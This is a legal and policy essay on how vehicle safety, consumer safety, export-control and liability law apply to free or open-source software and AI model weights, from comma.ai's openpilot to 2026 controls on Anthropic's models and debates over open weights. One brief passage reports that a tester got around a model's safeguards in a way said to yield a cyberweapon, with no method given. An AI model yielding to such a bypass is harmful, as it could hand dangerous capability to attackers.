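Tatarevic (2016), in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, goes through the order to comma.ai. NHTSA asked for, among other things:

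- the installation and user instructions
- the roads, speeds, traffic and weather in which a car with the device could operate safely, and the tests behind that answer
- a list of supported cars, and what the device would do in an unsupported one
- any analysis of whether the device affected a car's compliance with federal safety standards, including the one on rear-view mirrors
- the dates on which comma.ai planned to start selling and shipping

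Hotz had to reply by 10 November or risk a fine of $21,000 a day. He also had to sign the response under oath, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*.

The agency "strongly" encouraged Hotz to delay "selling or deploying" the device until he could ensure it was safe. The letter did not ask him to cancel it, as The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) pointed out. Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported that the letter warned that NHTSA could prohibit sales if the device proved defective. Tatarevic thought that comma.ai could have answered the questions in a day. Hotz instead cancelled the product on 28 October, writing on Twitter that he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers".

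### The free release

On 30 November comma.ai posted its driving software, openpilot, on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with plans for a device to run it. Tatarevic describes the device in *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public* as a OnePlus 3 smartphone in a 3D-printed case, with a circuit board that connects it to the car. The parts cost about $700 from six online shops. At first the software supported only two cars, a Honda and an Acura. Its MIT licence let anyone reuse the code, even in a paid product.

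Hotz said that "NHTSA only regulates physical products that are sold" and that open-source software was "a whole lot more like speech", according to Quartz's *To dodge regulators, a self-driving car startup released all their code*. VentureBeat reported that he did not tell NHTSA or California's vehicle regulator about the release beforehand, but promised to warn NHTSA before selling anything.

The free release had a commercial purpose. In an interview for *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016), Hotz compared it to Google giving away Android to keep people on Google's network. Hobbyists' cars would supply driving data, and comma.ai could later earn money from the network, for example by taking a share when an owner's car drove itself for Uber. The company's venture capital investors "loved" the idea. The release would have been very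 unlikely to count as a hobby under the EU's definition of commercial activity. Hotz's theory was narrower because it depended on the wording of an American statute.

### What the vehicle safety statute prohibits

That statute is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now in title 49 of the U.S. Code. Section 30112 prohibits several acts involving vehicles or equipment that don't comply with an applicable federal safety standard:

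- manufacturing them for sale
- selling them
- offering them for sale
- introducing them, or delivering them for introduction, in interstate commerce
- importing them

Three of these mention sale, while introduction and importing don't. Since Congress wrote "for sale" where it meant it, the natural reading is that introduction in interstate commerce doesn't require a sale. A narrower reading wouldn't make the phrase redundant, because it would still cover a manufacturer who ships unsold cars to a dealer in another state. But to adopt that reading, a court would have to add a condition that isn't in the text.

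The statute's definition of interstate commerce gives Hotz little help. It refers to "commerce" between places in different states, which leaves open whether a gift is commerce. The Supreme Court read similar words broadly in *United States v. Simpson* (1920), holding that a man who drove his own whisky across a state line for personal use had transported it in interstate commerce. Under that reading, sending a free device to a stranger in another state is probably interstate commerce too.

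Other parts of the statute do assume a sale. Section 30112 stops applying to most later transfers once someone has bought the item in good faith for a purpose other than resale, so an owner can sell a used car without certifying it again. Nobody buys a free item, so this exception, read literally, never protects the people who pass it on. A lawyer for comma.ai could argue that this result is absurd and that Congress had only trade in mind. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a neighbour who gives away a spare part, but less so for a company that publishes equipment for thousands of drivers.

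The prohibition's bigger gap is that it applies only where a federal standard exists, and the United States has no performance standard for systems that steer within a lane and follow traffic. The NTSB (2026), the independent board that investigates transport accidents, complained in March that carmakers are left to create and test to their own standards. Charging for openpilot would therefore have made little difference under this ban, unless the device interfered with something a standard does cover, such as the rear-view mirror.

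NHTSA's main power over such systems concerns defects. Once a manufacturer learns of a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment, sections 30118 to 30120 require it to notify the agency and the owners and to fix the defect for free. The statute defines a manufacturer as a person "manufacturing or assembling" vehicles or equipment, and it mentions resale only for importers. Hotz's claim is weakest here, because a company can manufacture something and learn that it is dangerous without selling it.

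Some recall requirements still fit free software badly. A manufacturer of add-on equipment must send defect notices to the most recent purchaser it knows of, but a developer who posts free code has no purchasers and may not know who the users are. That makes a recall harder to carry out, but it is a weak reason to think that Congress excused the manufacturer from attempting one.

### Is downloadable code vehicle equipment?

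Hotz's better argument was that he hadn't supplied a physical product. Section 30102 defines motor vehicle equipment to include a part or component "manufactured or sold" to replace or improve part of a car, or as an accessory or addition to one. The "or" again means that no sale is required. But Congress chose the words "part" and "component" in 1966, and it isn't obvious that they cover a software file.

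In an enforcement bulletin dated 20 September 2016, five weeks before its letter to Hotz, NHTSA stated that it considers software to be motor vehicle equipment, including updates that owners install later. This helps explain why the agency thought it could question a company whose main product was code. But NHTSA (2016) described the bulletin as "guidance only", without the force of law, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

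A court would probably accept the agency's view for software installed in a car. A program that controls when a car brakes functions as a component, and a carmaker could otherwise avoid a recall by blaming its code. It is less clear that source code is equipment before anyone has built or installed it, and the argument is even weaker for drawings of a phone case. Comma.ai could have used the same defence as the insulin projects, that it published instructions and each owner made the device. NHTSA could have replied that the company chose the parts, wrote the software and redesigned the kit to make it easier to assemble, so owners were only finishing comma.ai's product.

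The speech argument is separate, because it would matter even if the statute covered the code. IEEE Spectrum traced it to a series of American court cases in the 1990s that treated code as protected speech. That protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against a website that gave away a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Software that steers a car also does more than express an idea, so publishing a paper about openpilot's methods would have much stronger protection than distributing a version of the software that drivers can install.

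The MIT licence made no difference to any of this, because NHTSA never agreed to its disclaimer. IEEE Spectrum described the disclaimer as shifting legal responsibility to whoever downloads the code, and it may bind those users.

### Why owners can modify their own cars

The people who built the free device were in a safer position than comma.ai. Section 30122 prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling a safety feature that a manufacturer installed to meet a federal standard, but it doesn't cover individual owners. In many interpretation letters answering the public's questions about the statute, NHTSA's lawyers have confirmed that owners may modify their own vehicles without breaking this rule. The lawyers usually add that the agency discourages such modifications and that state law may be stricter.

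Suppose a driver in Ohio builds the device from comma.ai's plans and installs it in her Civic. She doesn't sell it or send it anywhere, and she can remove a safety feature from her own car without breaking section 30122. If she pays a local garage to install it instead, the garage has to make sure the device doesn't disable anything a federal standard requires. If she builds ten more and mails them to friends in Michigan for free, she starts to look like a manufacturer introducing equipment into interstate commerce.

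One reason for the difference is that a federal agency can supervise companies but not every private garage. Another is that Congress left the use of cars on the road mainly to the states, which license drivers and can inspect vehicles. Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous a modification is. A home-made system that fails to brake can kill people in other cars, just as a commercial one can. The exemption made more sense when a modification was one owner's work on one car. Now a developer can write a modification once and let thousands of owners install it, each of them outside the rule.

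### No ruling from the agency

NHTSA never said whether it agreed with Hotz. Its spokesman, Bryan Thomas, had no comment on the free version, according to Consumer Watchdog. The agency's lawyers also don't appear to have written an interpretation letter in which they considered free software or decided whether a gift is an introduction in interstate commerce.

NHTSA did not act after the free release, but its inaction settled no legal question. People sometimes describe the episode as a defeat for the regulator, and Tatarevic wrote at the time that Hotz "may have outsmarted" the agency. But the agency had reasons to wait that were unrelated to price. The software worked with only two car models, anyone who wanted it had to buy and assemble the parts, and the special order had concerned a product that no longer existed. If NHTSA had sent a second order and comma.ai had refused to answer, a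 court might have had to decide whether the company was a manufacturer.

By 2017 comma.ai was already selling Panda, an $88 device that plugs into a car and collects data about its operation, according to Reason's *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage*. Openpilot, the company's free software, learned from that data. A company that earns money from hardware that collects data for its free software can hardly claim to sell nothing. Hotz had not changed his view of the authorities, and told Fortune (2017) that they should "stay out of the way of the engineers".

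### The 2026 investigation

Comma.ai now sells the comma four, a windscreen-mounted device with cameras and a computer, for $999, the price of the product it cancelled ten years earlier. Its driver-assistance software, openpilot, is still free and open source. Openpilot reads data from the car and the cameras, then sends commands through the car's own controllers. In some cars it controls both steering and speed, while in others it only keeps the car in its lane, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article by the Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论. The device works with more than 350 car models.

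On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the evaluation covers about 30,000 devices from three generations of hardware and also names openpilot. Five cars with the devices had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA's early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

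The investigation could end without a recall. 汽车商业评论 notes that a device can be on without openpilot controlling the car, so investigators have to determine what was steering and braking in each crash. NHTSA quotes comma.ai's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have", but Lambert points out that the company's fine print requires drivers to stay alert and ready to take over.

By including openpilot, NHTSA has shown that it doesn't consider free software beyond its reach, at least when the same company sells the device that runs it. But because comma.ai now sells the device, NHTSA can find a defect in the device and its software together without deciding whether Hotz was right in 2016.

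Developers who sell no device may provide a better test. Because openpilot is open source, other people publish and maintain their own modified copies, called forks. NHTSA believes that some of the crashes may have involved forks, including at least one of the fatal ones, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 running a fork called FrogPilot hit an unoccupied police car stopped with its lights flashing in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died.

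If a fork's own changes caused a crash, its developers are the obvious people to fix the defect. Under the statute's wording, they could count as manufacturers of vehicle equipment, with a duty to notify NHTSA and repair the defect, even if they earned nothing. But they may be volunteers with no money for a recall and no list of users, so NHTSA would probably find it easier to pursue comma.ai. The agency could argue that the device is defective because it lets owners run unsafe software, and that the company could foresee this because it published the code for people to modify. Comma.ai could answer that a computer maker isn't responsible for every program its customers install, though that argument is weaker for a computer designed to steer a car.

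A recall would also work differently for the two groups. Comma.ai could send a corrected version of openpilot to its devices, as carmakers do with their own software. A driver who uses a fork would get the correction only if the fork's developers copy it into their version and the driver then installs the update.

### Vehicle type approval in the EU

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify for themselves that their products meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Under the EU's Regulation 2018/858, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle, and many of its systems and components, before the manufacturer can put them on the market.

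The Regulation uses the standard EU definition of making available on the market. It would therefore apply to a European company like comma.ai that gave away devices to build its data network, but probably not to a student who posted steering software as a hobby.

It is less clear whether the Regulation covers code alone. It defines systems and components as devices or assemblies of devices, and equipment as goods that someone can add to or install on a vehicle. The comma four fits the definition of equipment, but a GitHub repository fits none of these definitions well. The Regulation also bans certain parts and equipment that could seriously interfere with a car's essential safety systems, unless an authority has authorised them. The ban covers both their supply and their entry into service, meaning their first use in the Union. But it applies only to items the European Commission has listed,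 so it doesn't automatically cover a new kind of add-on.

Car owners in Europe have less freedom to modify their cars than owners in the United States, because national roadworthiness rules apply to cars already on the road. In Germany, a car loses its operating permit if a change to it is likely to endanger other road users. A driver in Munich who installs free steering software could therefore be driving a car without a valid operating permit, even if the developer in San Diego has broken no European law. This puts the legal risk on the driver, who is least able to judge the software, but it also means that an unapproved system doesn't become lawful to use on the road just because it was free.

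### A consumer safety law that covers gifts

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which applies to toys, electronics and most other household goods, deals with free supply more clearly than the vehicle statute does. Its main trigger is to "distribute in commerce", which the Act defines as selling a product in commerce, introducing or delivering it for introduction into commerce, or holding it for "sale or distribution" after its introduction. The words "or distribution" cover products held only to be given away, so the Act does not have the gap that protected Geborde, who had held his home-made drug for that purpose.

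Two other definitions also support reading the Act to cover free goods. Commerce includes "transportation" between states, so mailing a free toy from Ohio to Texas counts as commerce. A consumer product is an article that someone produces or distributes either for sale to consumers or for their "personal use, consumption or enjoyment". The second half of that definition would be largely unnecessary if the Act covered only goods that people buy.

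In August 2016, McDonald's and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the Act, recalled about 29 million Step-iT activity wristbands in the United States. Restaurants had given them out with children's meals. McDonald's had received more than 70 reports of problems, including seven of blisters, and offered families a free replacement toy.

The wristbands are an imperfect example of a gift because parents had paid for the meals. McDonald's also agreed to the recall, so no court had to rule on whether it had distributed the wristbands in commerce. The Act's definitions are therefore better evidence than the recall. The recall does show that the Commission's ordinary procedure works for promotional goods with no price of their own, and on a very large scale.

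Suppose a bank gives 5,000 new customers a desk robot with a built-in AI assistant, then learns that the battery can catch fire. The bank and the robot's manufacturer must tell the Commission, normally within 24 hours of having information that points to a substantial hazard, even though the robots were gifts. A hobbyist who built fifty robots and posted them to strangers for free would have no clear exemption either. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's rule that occasional supplies by hobbyists are in principle not commercial, so volunteers are protected largely because the Commission has more important cases to pursue.

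The Act applies to an "article" or a component of one, so software without a device is harder to fit into it. The robot's program is easily a component of the robot. An AI assistant that people download to their own phones may not be an article, and that argument would be the same if they paid for it.

The Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicle equipment because other agencies regulate them. This is a problem for Hotz's theory, because if free driving software isn't motor vehicle equipment, the exclusion doesn't apply, and its developer would have to persuade the Commission that the software isn't a consumer product either.

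## Export controls on AI that is shared without charge

The 1990s cases behind Hotz's claim that code is speech were about export controls. The people in them were giving their software away or trying to, but charging nothing did not help them. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations on the cross-border movement of goods, services, technology, information and money. The controls are mainly meant to keep useful things from hostile governments, and a foreign army can use something whether or not it paid for it.

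### Transfer abroad or to a foreign person

The main American export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Under BIS's *Part 734*, they cover all items in the United States and all items of American origin elsewhere, with some exclusions.

Sending software abroad is an export even if the software is free. Giving source code or technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, and this can happen in a conversation. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a recipient in Toronto forwards the file to Berlin, that is a re-export under the same rules.

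Price can still affect the penalty, because the maximum civil fine is the greater of twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum of more than $300,000. A gift's value may be hard to calculate, but the fixed sum still applies.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Software that isn't on BIS's list of sensitive items can go to most countries without one, but the exporter must still check the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The student could probably send the email-sorting agent to a friend in Toronto without a licence, but would generally need one to send it to an organisation on the Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.

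### Posting to everyone and sending to one person

Most free software escapes these checks because it is publicly available. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology and software fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon" their "further dissemination". Posting them on a website that anyone can visit is enough to meet this condition.

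Suppose an American researcher wants to share the weights of a protein-design model she has trained. If she posts them on a public repository for anyone to download and pass on, nobody needs a licence, even if a chemist at a laboratory on the Entity List downloads them. If she instead emails the same file to that chemist without charge, she exports an item subject to the EAR and generally needs a licence.

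If the chemist worked at an ordinary university in Toronto, the email would probably need no licence unless the weights were on the control list, but the researcher would still have to check before sending it. Encrypting the file would not avoid a licence requirement. BIS does not count sending a properly encrypted file as an export, but giving the chemist the key would need the same permission as giving him the weights.

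Small changes in how she shares the weights can change the result:

| How the researcher shares the weights | Are they subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|
| Posts them publicly, with no limit on passing them on | No |
| Sells copies to anyone who pays, with no limit on passing them on | No |
| Emails them to one colleague abroad | Yes |
| Sends them to a foreign co-author before publishing them with a joint paper | Probably not |
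| Lets only researchers she has approved download them | Probably |
| Posts them publicly but forbids users to redistribute them | Probably |

Work that is for sale can count as published, because § 734.7 includes subscriptions that anyone may buy. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" that an author sends to foreign co-authors, intending to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it. Weights arguably fit that phrase, but the exclusion would cover them only if the author plans to publish the weights as well as the paper.

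The exclusion is oddest when downloads require approval. A developer who checks users' identities before releasing a risky model is more careful than one who posts it for everybody, yet the careful developer is the one who stays subject to the EAR. The usual defence of the exclusion, that a licence for one recipient achieves nothing once everyone can have the file, is a good reason not to control weights that are already public. It does not explain why a developer should be free to publish them in the first place. The freedom to publish rests on the value of open research and on the constitutional protection of speech, which the 1990s cases tested.

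### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. Acquaintances posted it on American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and copies soon appeared abroad. At the time, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department.

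The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and a federal grand jury in California heard evidence. In January 1996 prosecutors announced that they would not charge him and gave no reason. So no court decided whether posting a free program on an American server counts as exporting it, or whether Zimmermann was responsible for what other people had posted.

In 1995, while the investigation was still open, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could send abroad without a licence. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. According to BIS, a printed book of encryption code is still not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk can be.

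### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, including its source code. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export it, and he sued in 1995. A federal district court in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking).

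In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too little protection against delay or a wrong decision. But the court soon withdrew that opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules in the ways Bernstein feared. The withdrawn 1999 opinion has no force as precedent, though people often cite it as settled law.

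*Junger v. Daley* (2000) arose when Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version. A district court ruled against him because it considered code mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

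The Sixth Circuit held that Junger's code was speech, but it did not strike down the licensing rules or hold that he had a right to export the code. It accepted that the government may regulate what code does if an important interest justifies the restriction, and it sent the case back for reconsideration under the new, more relaxed rules.

### Encryption code today

In January 2000, new rules eased export controls on public encryption code to take account of the open-source approach to software (Federal Register, 2000). The change applied to code that users could build into commercial products without agreeing to pay a fee or royalty, so price, unusually, made a difference.

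BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* has since dropped that condition, but encryption code still has stricter rules than other published software. Posting it where people abroad can download it counts as an export unless the developer takes precautions, and publication alone doesn't exempt it from the EAR. Public source code is exempt if it uses standard cryptography. If it uses a non-standard method, the developer must first email the government a copy or the web address. The Linux Foundation recommends that open-source projects ask whether their code is subject to the EAR before they look for a licence or an exception. Many AI agents use only standard encryption for their internet connections, so their developers can usually publish the source code without emailing the government.

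Price still matters in one piece of official guidance. BIS gives the example of a mass-market app containing encryption that users can download "free of charge". After a one-off classification step, the app counts as publicly available and is no longer subject to the EAR. The guidance suggests that this route would be harder for the developer of a paid app, even though material that people have to buy can qualify under § 734.7 itself.

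BIS justifies its special treatment of encryption software by the software's "functional capacity" rather than by any information it conveys. With this wording, BIS anticipates the First Amendment objection that the controls restrict speech.

### Defense Distributed and printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit run by Cody Wilson, posted free files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol made on a 3D printer. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson to take the files down because he might have exported controlled technical data without a licence. He complied and sued two years later.

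In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let Wilson post the files while the case continued. It held that the possible permanent harm to national security outweighed a temporary limit on his speech, but did not decide whether the limit was constitutional. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement.

In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's rules to the EAR. Under the ordinary exclusion, anyone could then have posted gun files freely, but BIS added a paragraph to § 734.7 that keeps files subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver. The states sued again, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2021 because Congress had barred courts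 from reviewing the transfer.

BIS has twice narrowed the exclusion for one kind of software that it considers dangerous. As with a gun file, a computer can run a file of weights without the user understanding it, but weights have many more harmless uses.

### The EU's public-domain exception

The EU controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses under Regulation 2021/821. An export includes making software available electronically to people outside the EU, whether or not they pay. Notes to the Regulation's control list exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which here means available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone is not such a restriction, so software released under an open-source licence can qualify for the exemption.

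A researcher in Munich who posts her weights publicly is therefore in much the same position as one in Boston. If she emails them to one colleague in Toronto, she exports them but needs authorisation only if they are on the control list or a special end-use rule applies. The list attached to the Regulation in 2021 had no entry for model weights.

The EU rules differ from the American ones in two ways. The EU's exception covers encryption software in the public domain and doesn't require a separate notice for unusual encryption methods. The EU also has no general equivalent of a deemed export, so the researcher can usually hand the weights to a Canadian colleague in her own laboratory. In Boston, the answer would depend on whether weights are technology, which the deemed-export rule covers, or object code (software in the form a computer runs), which it doesn't. BIS classed them as technology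 when it first tried to control them.

### The January 2025 control on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the rule tightened controls on advanced chips and added AI model weights to the control list for the first time, under the classification number 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

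The entry didn't cover published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, since there is little point in controlling a model when a better one is free to download. The rule's reach therefore depended on what open-weight developers chose to release, and one developer could free its competitors' closed models from control by publishing a strong model.

The rule also covered closed weights produced outside the United States with certain advanced chips that are subject to the EAR, including fine-tuned weights. A foreign developer could therefore need an American licence to send such a model to anyone, unless it had posted the weights publicly.

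Developers were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The government has not formally repealed the rule, though commentators often describe it as gone. Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the repeal was only planned and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

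*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In mid-2026 another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, still described the rule as unenforced but not rescinded, and the August text of the EAR still contains the part about foreign-made weights. A developer who privately sends the weights of a very large model abroad therefore relies on a promise of non-enforcement, which the government could reverse much faster than it could write a new rule.

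### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The administration soon used a different tool to control a model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. An executive order in early June had set up a voluntary framework under which the government would vet the most advanced models before release. The framework is still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System...* (Center for American Progress) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

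On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

A tester, reportedly from Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the workaround could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only minor weaknesses, which the government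 already knew about and other public models could also find. In *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (AP, 2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

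### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS can send these letters without warning or public consultation, and had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis strange. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to foreign nationals from everywhere. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

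A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic's users never received the models, which stayed on servers. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and it stated in 2016 that technology is not "released" to someone who only has potential access to it. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been unnecessary if the existing rules clearly covered remote use.

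The government has two replies. The first is that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The second, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. That could justify a control on those answers, but justifying a ban on all foreign use would require evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

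A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge little to decide.

### Could the same letter reach published weights?

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems too generous, because the public could use Fable but couldn't download it. The exclusion would be a much better defence for a developer who had already posted the weights. An "is informed" letter adds a licence requirement to items subject to the EAR. As the rules stand, published weights are not subject to the EAR, so the letter would not apply to them.

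The letter might work if it arrived before the developer published the weights. Section 734.7 excludes software from the EAR only once it "has been made available to the public", so weights that a developer plans to post tomorrow are still subject to the EAR today. BIS could argue that uploading them to a public site is an export that needs a licence. The developer would reply that the upload is the act of publication, which the exclusion exists to protect. The developer's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, but the wording could also support BIS's reading.

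BIS could also amend § 734.7, as it did for gun files. The exclusion is a regulation, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before changing it. But the statute behind American sanctions expressly protects "informational materials", and only Congress could remove that protection.

Either step would revive the argument in *Junger*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. The case for weights is weaker than Junger's because people can read source code but not a list of billions of numbers. But researchers do share weights so others can examine and extend their work. Even if a court accepted that as speech, the government could still try to regulate what the model does.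 An unexplained letter from the government would be hard to defend because it would have much the same faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules in 1999.

An export control imposed after publication would achieve little. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. BIS might stop a developer from posting an improved version, but it could not stop people abroad from sharing the old one.

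### Proposals to restrict open weights

Washington has debated several further restrictions since June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If it covered open-weight models, the power to block would matter most before release, for the reason Khawam gives. The Remote Access Security Act would bring hosted models more firmly under export control but leave published weights outside it, giving developers who face a licence requirement another reason to post the weights.

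Most of the debate has been about Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on them in the summer, in response to claims that Chinese developers had distilled American models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and that another proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

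Supporters of restrictions worry about biological weapons, cyberattacks, censorship, and sensitive data reaching Beijing. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the strongest concerns for downloadable weights, because no supplier can cut off a dangerous user's access. The concern about data is weaker, since someone who runs a Chinese model on their own computer does not have to send anything to China.

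Opponents reply that restrictions would hurt American businesses more than China. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access because open weights lower the cost of AI across industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The savings are real even though these companies have an interest in cheap models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to the fear that free models will destroy investment in better ones. It argues that free substitutes are little threat if customers still pay for the best models, and that if customers switch, that is competition.

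Export controls also work poorly for foreign models. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List restricts what Americans may send to it, such as chips and unpublished software, but does not stop Americans from downloading its weights. The US government cannot easily prevent foreign releases either. Lawfare reports that the day after the letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an open-source licence and advertised that any business could run it.

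Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but thinks that the industry's campaign went too far. It thinks developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Such a duty would apply before release, when the developer can still change the model, and would not depend on where the person who downloads it lives.

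## Who pays when free AI causes harm

Someone injured by an AI product usually has to sue to recover the cost of their hospital bills. Regulators can fine the developer, order a recall or stop a release, but these measures don't compensate people who have already been injured. Civil liability has its own triggers, which don't always match those of the safety rules.

### Strict liability and negligence

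An injured person can usually make two kinds of claim. Under strict liability, she has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. In negligence, she has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and injured her as a result.

Strict liability puts a heavy burden on people who trade in products, so courts and legislators tied it to the market. Negligence doesn't depend on a sale. A man who lends his neighbour a ladder he knows is cracked, without mentioning the crack, can owe her compensation if she falls. The American Law Institute's 1965 rules take a similar approach to anyone who supplies an object and has reason to know that it is dangerous, and the commentary expressly includes donors and lenders. A developer who knows that her free dosing program misreads some meals, and keeps quiet,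 is in much the same position, although a court would first have to extend a rule about physical objects to software.

Safety rules can still help an injured person. Under the EU's new liability law, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A developer with no duties under the safety rules can't break them, so people injured by her product have to prove the defect some other way.

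### The EU's new liability directive

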